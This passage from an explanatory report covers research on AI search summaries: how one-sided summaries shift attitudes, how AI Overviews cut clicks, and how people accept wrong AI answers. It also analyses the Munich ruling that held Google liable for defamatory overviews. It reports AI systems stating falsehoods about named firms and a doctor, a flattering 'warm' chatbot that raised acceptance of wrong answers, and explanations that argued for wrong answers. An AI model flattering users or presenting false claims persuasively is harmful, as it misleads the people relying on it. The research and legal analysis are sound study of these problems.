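A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is modest for one person but noticeable across a population. Someone who read the summary of benefits would have a more favourable attitude than someone who saw no summary about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

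Only the summaries of harms clearly affected intentions and policy support. However, the difference between the two kinds of summary was small enough to be chance, so these results do not establish that warnings are more powerful. The researchers measured policy support by asking about restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, and scores fell after a summary of harms. Lower scores mean greater support for restrictions only if the researchers had reversed the scale, as their interpretation implies.

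The summary's position on the page mattered little. Moving it from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, and only the increase for harms was statistically significant on its own. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI in general. For summaries of harms, the researchers found no sign that the effect on attitudes depended on familiarity or trust. An AI warning may therefore influence even people who report little trust in AI. This evidence is tentative because participants reported their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which could have affected their answers.

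About one in five participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had included an AI summary. Excluding these participants did not change the main results.

### What the summary added

According to Yiwei Xu and colleagues, the summaries contained only information that was also in the search results. Someone who saw a summary of benefits therefore read the benefits twice and the harms once. The effect could come from this repetition, from the convenience of a short list or from the authority of an AI label. The experiment can't separate these causes, because no group saw the same paragraph under a human author's name. A one-sided summary written by a person might have the same effect on readers of a balanced page.

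A change in attitude was not necessarily for the worse. The researchers chose the even split of four benefits and four harms, and it was not an estimate of the evidence. Raw milk can carry bacteria that cause kidney failure, so a summary of its harms may be closer to the evidence than an even split. But the summary of harms for genetically modified food repeated a fear with little scientific support, that altered genes could affect human DNA and lead to cancer. The experiment measured persuasion in both cases, but most scientists would call the result an error only in the second.

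### Whether real summaries would have the same effect

Participants did not choose the query, could not click on anything and saw invented web addresses with no reputation. They gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. In real searches, the summary's effect might be weaker if a familiar source disagrees with it, or stronger if people see similar summaries repeatedly.

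The largest difference is probably the instruction to cover only one side. The two kinds of summary moved attitudes by almost the same amount in opposite directions, so a summary that gave both sides equal space might not have changed the average attitude. This is a guess, because no group saw such a summary, but it suggests that the effect of real summaries depends on how one-sided they are.

AI search products can give very one-sided answers to one-sided questions. For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to several of these products in August 2025. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked any statement for one of the sides. By this measure, 69.7% of answers from GPT-5 with web search and more than 83% of Perplexity's were one-sided. The measure is lenient, since a single sentence for the other side was enough to avoid the label.

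The questions, however, invited one-sided answers. One example asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, which naturally leads to a list of reasons. Venkit and colleagues also report that GPT-5's deep research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report, gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" wording of one debate. These rates are therefore too high for neutral questions such as "what should I know about raw milk?", the query on the mock page. They are more relevant to people whose questions already contain an opinion. A one-sided answer may change these people's opinions less, because they may already lean that way, but it could make them more certain.

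AI often removes slant when it summarises a single article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* tested AI browsers and found that 36% of right-leaning articles on abortion and 29% of left-leaning ones received neutral summaries. The browsers added slant less often. Among neutral articles, 9% of those from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and 6% of those from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning ones. A search summary combines several pages, so its balance also depends on which pages the system selects.

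Readers sometimes notice when an answer leaves out a side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people to rate AI answers to political questions, and one-sidedness was among the common reasons they gave for disliking an answer. Readers of the mock pages also had a good chance to notice that the summary was one-sided, because the missing arguments were in the results on the same page, but their attitudes still moved towards the summary.

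## Whether people click, check and notice errors

Browsing records show what people open in ordinary searches, and laboratory tests with wrong answers show whether they notice errors. The ratings from Li and Aral and from Yiwei Xu and colleagues do not show whether people would have opened a source or caught an error in their own searches.

### Clicks in ordinary searches

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that they visited Google search pages 91,121 times in March 2025 and that about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1%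 of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session, meaning they left the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

These rates are probably too low. Pew had the addresses of searches made in March but downloaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April. If someone had clicked a link that was gone by then, Pew counted the click as leaving Google for another site. This matters most for links in overviews, which change quickly, as the 40-day audit showed. Pew also looked at no more than three sources per overview. The true rate could be several times 1%, which would still be low.

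The gap between 8% and 15% does not prove that overviews stop people from clicking, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types their bank's name will click through to its site, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not click anything, with or without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues accounted for each person's habits, the query's length, and whether it began with a question word or contained both a noun and a verb. The differences remained, but two queries can match on all these points and still have different purposes. For searches that were not questions, people ended their sessions markedly more often when an overview appeared. The increase was much smaller for questions, after which people tended to stop browsing even without an overview.

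### What happens when the overview disappears

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed overviews at random, so their results can show cause and effect. They recruited 1,065 people in the US in January 2026, had them install a Chrome extension, and followed each for up to two weeks. One group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

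| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had an overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google had an overview | Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Google had no overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google had no overview | Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks to outside sites by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by a third. The last two rows are a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small differences between the groups there could be chance. People in both groups searched about equally often, so those who saw overviews did not make up for the lost visits with extra searches. Google had an overview for about 42% of searches, so overviews reduced outside sites' total clicks from Google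 by roughly 15% in this sample.

Nearly the whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In that position, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and the first ordinary result lost about half of its clicks. Overviews lower down made no difference (0.69 and 0.68 clicks per search). Position may not be the only reason, since Google may place overviews lower when people want to visit a site.

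After the two weeks, people who had seen overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who had not, and they rated information no easier to find and the results no better. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. But a single set of ratings covering two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on some searches. The participants were also desktop Chrome users recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies, so phone users might respond differently.

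Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, and their new estimates are a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click, according to the trade news site PPC Land. They also tested Google's claim that overviews send websites better visits. If overviews had mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that there was also no measurable difference in how often people returned to the search page. The lost visits were therefore probably much like the ones that remained.

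Links inside overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If this is a share of the clicks on pages with an overview, that is about three clicks per 100 such searches, more than Pew found but still few.

The extension sent a third group of 295 people to Google's AI Mode for every search. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers' sites much less than the group using ordinary Google, but people willing to put up with AI Mode for two weeks may not be typical.

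### What a missing click means

A person who doesn't click may have trusted the overview blindly, found a simple answer, or given up. Even among searches for which Google had no overview, about half ended without a click in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The research company SparkToro estimated that 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

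In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Microsoft researchers (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) had trained judges watch recordings of complete search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded. Of 1,895 searches without a click, the judges rated 53.2% successful and 46.8% unsuccessful. Of 5,009 searches with a click, they rated 6.5% unsuccessful. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches. But the results show that counting searches without clicks, as publishers and researchers often do, mixes satisfied users with frustrated ones.

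When people don't click on a result, they have probably found what they wanted if they spend time on the results page, scroll little and don't rephrase their query, but probably haven't if they scan the whole page and try again. A program that used such clues to classify these searches had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect version of this program couldn't detect when people believe wrong answers. The judges inferred success from what people did, and someone who believes a wrong answer will leave just as someone who read a right one would. To measure overreliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and see whether people accept them.

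### Accepting wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT-4o in June 2024. Their final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in those nine wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) than in the 33 right ones (5.97).

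The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19. Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, in 11 cases people reached the right answer when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from a source that the answer was based on the wrong board size. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people looked at sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

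Sixteen people are too few for firm conclusions, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one answer from an invented AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

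| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Compared with that row, an explanation made people accept more answers of both kinds, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When an answer had both, the explanation cancelled most of the protection that the links gave against wrong answers.

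Which version leaves people with the most correct answers depends on how often the system is right. If that share is p, the share of people who end up with the correct answer is:

p × (right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (1 − wrong answers accepted)

In the experiment, the system was right half the time, and links alone did best, with 52.6% correct answers against 51.5% for links with an explanation. If the system were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, links with an explanation would do better, with 74% against 69%. The two do equally well when the system is right about 57% of the time. For a fairly reliable system, explanations can therefore raise the total number of correct answers while making the remaining errors harder to catch, and the harm outweighs the gain if one of those errors concerns the dose of a medicine.

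Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The gap suggests that some readers noticed the contradictions, but part of it may come from the questions themselves, because the researchers had not planted the contradictions and only three questions had them.

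An experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, summarised in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), found a similar pattern in shopping. People researched consumer products with either a conventional search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those with the AI tool needed fewer queries and were more satisfied, but they tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low.

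### Who checks, and when

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each received links with four answers, but 189 never opened one and only 45 opened at least one for every answer. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, so they still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases. People who had links but didn't open them got it right 24.2% of the time. When Theta was right, the two groups were correct 81.7% and 74.8% of the time. The links may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because careful people are more likely to click.

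Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the most activity, with about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. The sample is too small to establish a precise rate, but being asked to judge accuracy should have encouraged the students to check more than people normally do.

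Yazan and colleagues studied how people decide whether to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong half the time. People could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Checking was mostly a habit, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether an answer was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether people checked it.

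People did not check more often when an answer needed it. Those who trusted chatbots more in general visited other sources less and accepted more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected right answers as well as wrong ones, so neither attitude helped people tell the two apart.

More surprisingly, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. One asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, which did so in a 2001 study, but many websites credit Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous 2006 study. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that confirmed it. People who consulted other AI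 tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The kind of person who consults several tools may therefore explain the overall difference.

Half of the participants got a "warm" version of the chatbot that used emojis and opened with praise for the question. The warm version had no detectable effect on how often they checked, but when it was wrong, they agreed with it more than the other participants agreed with the standard version. All these results come from people willing to install tracking software, and many others dropped out when they learned about it.

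### Why links can both mislead and help

Li and Aral found that links raise trust whether or not they are valid, while Kim and colleagues found that links help people reject wrong answers. These results are compatible because anyone who sees a link can take it as a sign that the answer has support, but only people who open it find out what the page contains. Both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links lowered the share of people who accepted the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%, but raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those answers were still wrong.

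Links can reassure every reader but correct only those who open them, so their overall effect depends on how many people do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened links for 26% of the answers that had any. If opening a link caused the whole 13-point improvement on wrong answers, links would prevent about three mistakes per 100 wrong answers at that rate, and about one per 800 at the 1% rate that Pew measured. People probably check a medicine more often than a film's running time, so the 1% does not show how they behave when much is at stake.

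Whether opening a source helps people catch an error also depends on what the page contains. Kim and colleagues used mostly accurate pages, which gave people a fair chance to find the error. Li and Aral's faulty links were broken or irrelevant, so opening one would have raised doubts about the citation without supplying a better answer. A page that contains the same mistake as the answer is even less helpful. Germain's article about the hot dog contest also said he came first, so anyone who opened it would have had to notice that it was on his own website.

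### Designs that help people tell right from wrong

A design succeeds if it widens the gap between how much people rely on right answers and how much on wrong ones, not if it simply lowers trust.

Independent search results pass this test. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults rated the accuracy of AI-written answers to general questions. Some answers were true, some contained a small error and some a large one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw Google's top three results for the question, and a third had to run their own search.

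| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | True answer | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With the person's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points above answers with a small error. Giving people search results widened the gap to 0.62 points, and having them search for themselves widened it to 0.74. Both lowered belief in the errors, but only people's own searches also raised belief in the true answers. The search results were equally good in both groups, with a correct answer among them about nine times in ten. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system presents evidence that it is right. Even after searching, people still rated answers with a small error above 3 out of 5. The experiment required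 people to search, which few would do for every answer at home.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared other kinds of help. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model. The study reports how many answers people accepted and how many they judged correctly. Combined with the 30% error rate, those figures let us estimate roughly how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

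| Help with checking | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 25 |

People accepted fewer answers when shown passages instead of the full article, and the drop was about the same for right and wrong answers. In both groups, the acceptance rate was about 65 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so passages saved time without making people any better or worse at telling them apart. With AI explanations the gap was below 40 points, because people accepted well over half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly shows this problem, because 70% of the answers were right and someone who accepts nearly everything still does well. Accuracy was 85.7% with the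 full article and 80.8% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

The explanations were at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that argue both for and against an answer might do less harm, and earlier research cited in the study suggests that they reduce overreliance without eliminating it. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries people did better with the full article than with AI explanations.

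For AI search, these results support showing the relevant passage beside each claim rather than adding more text from the model. Reading a passage takes less effort than opening a page. It would also be easier to spot claims that no cited page mentions, the most common failure in the 40-day audit, because there would be no matching passage to show. The idea still needs testing in a real product, because Irons and colleagues excluded people who did not look at the help they had, and users of AI search can ignore passages as easily as links.

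It is less clear whether displaying the system's confidence helps. Kim and colleagues note that, in earlier studies, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on the right answers and others did not. Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust, but perhaps in other claims as well as the doubtful ones. Such a signal helps only if it mostly marks wrong answers, since random marks would lower trust without matching it more closely to accuracy.

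Companies that judge designs by user satisfaction may prefer the ones that help people least in noticing errors. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants rated the AI system lower when they had search results to compare it with (about 3.3 out of 5, against 3.55 without them), apparently because they caught more of its mistakes. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the group given AI explanations missed the most errors but reported the highest trust in the fact-extracting AI, at 5.4 out of 7. Trust was 4.3 in the group given passages and 4.1 in the group given the full article.

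## The Munich ruling that an AI Overview is Google's own statement

A wrong AI answer about someone can harm them even if they never read it. Two German publishers took Google to court after AI Overviews linked them to scams. On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled that the overviews were Google's own statements and ordered Google to stop making most of the claims in them. The order is a preliminary injunction, a fast form of legal protection. The publishers received no damages, but Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order.

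One of the publishers is a Munich company with 12 brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The first overview appeared on 20 January 2026 in a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. It began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, a second overview added surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages to the list.

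Google's system had mixed up the publishers with other firms. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those firms, and the page cited first, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company, according to the official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026).

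### Direct and indirect liability

Suppose a blogger falsely accuses a baker of fraud. In German law, the blogger is a direct infringer, because the accusation is the blogger's own. A search engine that lists the blog post is at most an indirect infringer, because it only helps people find someone else's statement. Neither kind of liability requires fault, as the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. A court can therefore order the blogger to stop making the accusation even if the blogger believed it.

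Indirect infringers have fewer duties. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine must act only when someone has told it about a violation that is obvious at first glance. But a company can lose this protection by adopting other people's content as its own. Judges decide whether it has done so by asking how a reasonable average user would understand the page. The Munich case therefore depended on whether an AI Overview is more like the blog post or the link to it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes this as the difference between authorship and retrieval.

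### The court's reasoning

The judges first considered the form of the text. A results page shows links and short extracts, whereas these overviews answered the query with "Yes" and arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used. The judges gave most weight to the content, because none of the linked pages contained the alleged connection to the other firms. They held Google responsible for the result because it had introduced the system and it alone could influence the algorithms.

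The Federal Court of Justice had given two main reasons why search engines have reduced liability. Nobody could use the internet without them, and they cannot investigate the claims on millions of websites whose owners they have no contact with. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because links already make the web usable without the overviews, and Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone.

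Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that under press law, a publisher is liable for a false front-page headline that can be understood on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The judges considered an overview similarly complete in itself, and added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

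Finally, reduced liability would have left the publishers with nobody to sue, because the law firm had not accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also have ignored a false claim that took careful examination to disprove.

The judges suggested that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. The ruling doesn't establish that Google must check every overview before showing it.

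### Why support from a source was not enough

Google submitted online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, poor service and changes of name. Some of the claims in the overviews may have come from such reviews. The judges prohibited these claims too, including the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries. Because the claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. Google also could not treat the claims as other people's statements, because the overviews had reworded them.

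This standard is stricter than the audits' test of whether sources support an overview. An overview that accurately paraphrased a false review would pass the audit but could still be unlawful.

The judges classed other parts of the overviews as opinion, including the description of the business practices as dubious. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but that description relied on the false connection to other firms. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

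The publishers lost on two points. The judges considered the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection agency too harmless to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not disproved it. The judges also refused to prohibit the claim that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a disreputable way, saying that neither overview contained it. This is puzzling, because the last sentence of the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, warns of a known scam that does exactly that. The judges may have read the sentence as describing the scam and not the publishers, but they do not explain.

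### Google's case and the evidence

Google said in a statement on 11 June that overviews are designed to reflect information on the web, that the overwhelming majority are accurate, and that people can "dig deeper and verify" (quoted in The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It also noted that the decision was not final. Google later told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

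The first two claims are largely right for ordinary searches. In the 40-day audit, cited pages supported 89% of claims, and in Oumi's test 91% of answers were correct. But the audit's most common failure was a claim that no cited page mentioned, which is what happened to the publishers. Neither study tested overviews about the reputation of small companies, where a system can easily confuse similar names. A good average is also no defence for Google in such a case, because the publishers were suing over two particular texts.

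The claim that people can verify an overview is weaker, because they click its links on at most a few per cent of searches. Even clicking might not have helped in this case, because the first link led to a lawyer's warning about a scam, and readers would have had to notice that it was about a different company.

Some of the court's premises are also open to question. The judges cited no research on how people read overviews, and the overviews carried the label "Overview with AI" and a menu with further explanations. Still, most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues accepted wrong answers even when they had links, which makes the comparison with front-page readers plausible.

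Google controls the algorithms, but other people can influence the results, as Germain showed with his invented hot dog contest. The court's point about checking is stronger, because the 40-day audit used an automated method to compare overviews with their cited pages, and Google could do the same, at least when someone complains. Such a check could have shown that no cited page connected the publishers with the other firms, but it would not have caught false claims copied from reviews.

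Google also argued that there was no risk of repetition because the disputed texts no longer appeared. The judges disagreed, since the algorithms could produce the claims again and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent it. The 40-day audit supports the judges on this point, because it found constant changes in wording.

### Other German decisions

| Court and date | Disputed AI text | Area of law | Who won |
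|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery | Abuse of market power | Google |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Post by the chatbot Grok about an association's state funding | Personality rights, which protect reputation | The association |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Answers from a cosmetic clinic's chatbot about its doctors | Unfair competition | A consumer association |
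| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode answers listing imitations of branded perfumes | Trade marks and unfair competition | Google |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | AI Mode answer about a doctor | Personality rights | The doctor |

In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons objected to a sentence in an AI Overview that could suggest the operation cuts through the penis itself. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges dismissed the case because the next lines explained that surgeons only loosen ligaments. But they considered it entirely possible that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. They also classed overviews as search results under the EU's Digital Markets Act, so an overview may count as a search result under one law and as Google's own statement under another.

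The Hamburg case was simpler because Grok posts on X under its own account. LG Hamburg (2025) held that the company running the account had adopted the posts by presenting them there. In the Hamm case, a clinic's chatbot said two doctors held specialist titles they did not have (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*), and the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct (Härting, *A chatbot gone astray*). Hamm is a weaker precedent for AI search than its similar outcome suggests, because a clinic knows its own doctors' qualifications, whereas Google summarises pages about strangers.

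The Berlin ruling came four days after the Munich one and contradicts it on two points. LG Berlin II (2026) found that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google does not steer what an overview contains, because the content depends on what others have published.

The rulings conflict partly because the cases were different. Under trade mark law, the perfume company had to show that Google was using its brand names in Google's own commercial communication. It objected to the use of the names whatever the source, so the judges did not have to consider a damaging claim that appeared on none of the linked pages. But the two courts also made opposite assumptions about what users think, and neither cited any evidence for them.

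The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to suppress too much. Google could, for example, stop showing overviews for any search that combines a company's name with "scam", even when a warning would be justified.

So far, the Munich reasoning has had more influence on cases about reputation. In Aachen, a doctor learned from a colleague that AI Mode was attributing another man's criminal conviction to him. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the newspaper articles that AI Mode linked to did not name him. Google refused to act on his complaint, even after a lawyer's letter. The judges relied expressly on the Munich ruling and added that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to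 its own AI. As in Munich, Google already knew about the complaint, so the case does not settle whether Google is liable for errors nobody has reported.

### Appeals and cases outside Germany

Google announced in June that it planned to appeal the Munich ruling, but no appeal decision is known as of December 2026. German law does not allow appeals in injunction cases like this one to go beyond a higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on AI Overviews only in a full lawsuit. It may rule on the related question of chatbots sooner, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

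DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that a 2024 Canadian decision also held a company to what its chatbot had told a customer. In the United States, PPC Land lists two defamation suits against Google. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in March 2025 over an invented claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued for $15 million over false AI-generated statements. Both suits rely on different law from the Munich case, so the German reasoning may not help the plaintiffs.

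EU regulation has so far added little on attribution. The Munich judges found that the EU's AI Act gave the publishers only the right to complain to a supervisory authority. According to Grünecker, the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content is not binding and focuses on transparency and risk management. The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025, but PPC Land says that case is about traffic and payment. More prominent links alone would not have protected the publishers in Munich, since the overview already linked to a page that didn't mention them. A rule requiring the supporting passage to appear beside each claim would have been more useful.

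### What liability can and cannot correct

The Munich ruling helps identifiable people and companies stop false statements that damage their reputation. The Frankfurt and Hamm decisions suggest that competition law could cover some other false statements, such as wrong medical information that harms a clinic's business. But most of the errors in the audits have no obvious claimant. For example, a false statement in an overview that a cheese is safe to eat during pregnancy doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

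This kind of liability also does not cover most bias. German law generally requires people to tolerate true statements about themselves, even harmful ones. If 950 of a shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied and 50 have provable complaints, an overview that mentions only the complaints would give a badly distorted picture without containing a false sentence. The Munich judges also held that a court cannot prohibit a conclusion that readers draw for themselves, unless the text leaves them no other. An answer that presents a tentative scientific finding as certain, or relies on one side's sources in a political debate, would usually not create liability either.

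Even people with a good case have to find out about the false answer and prove that it appeared. The doctor in Aachen found out only because a colleague had searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from work. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time.
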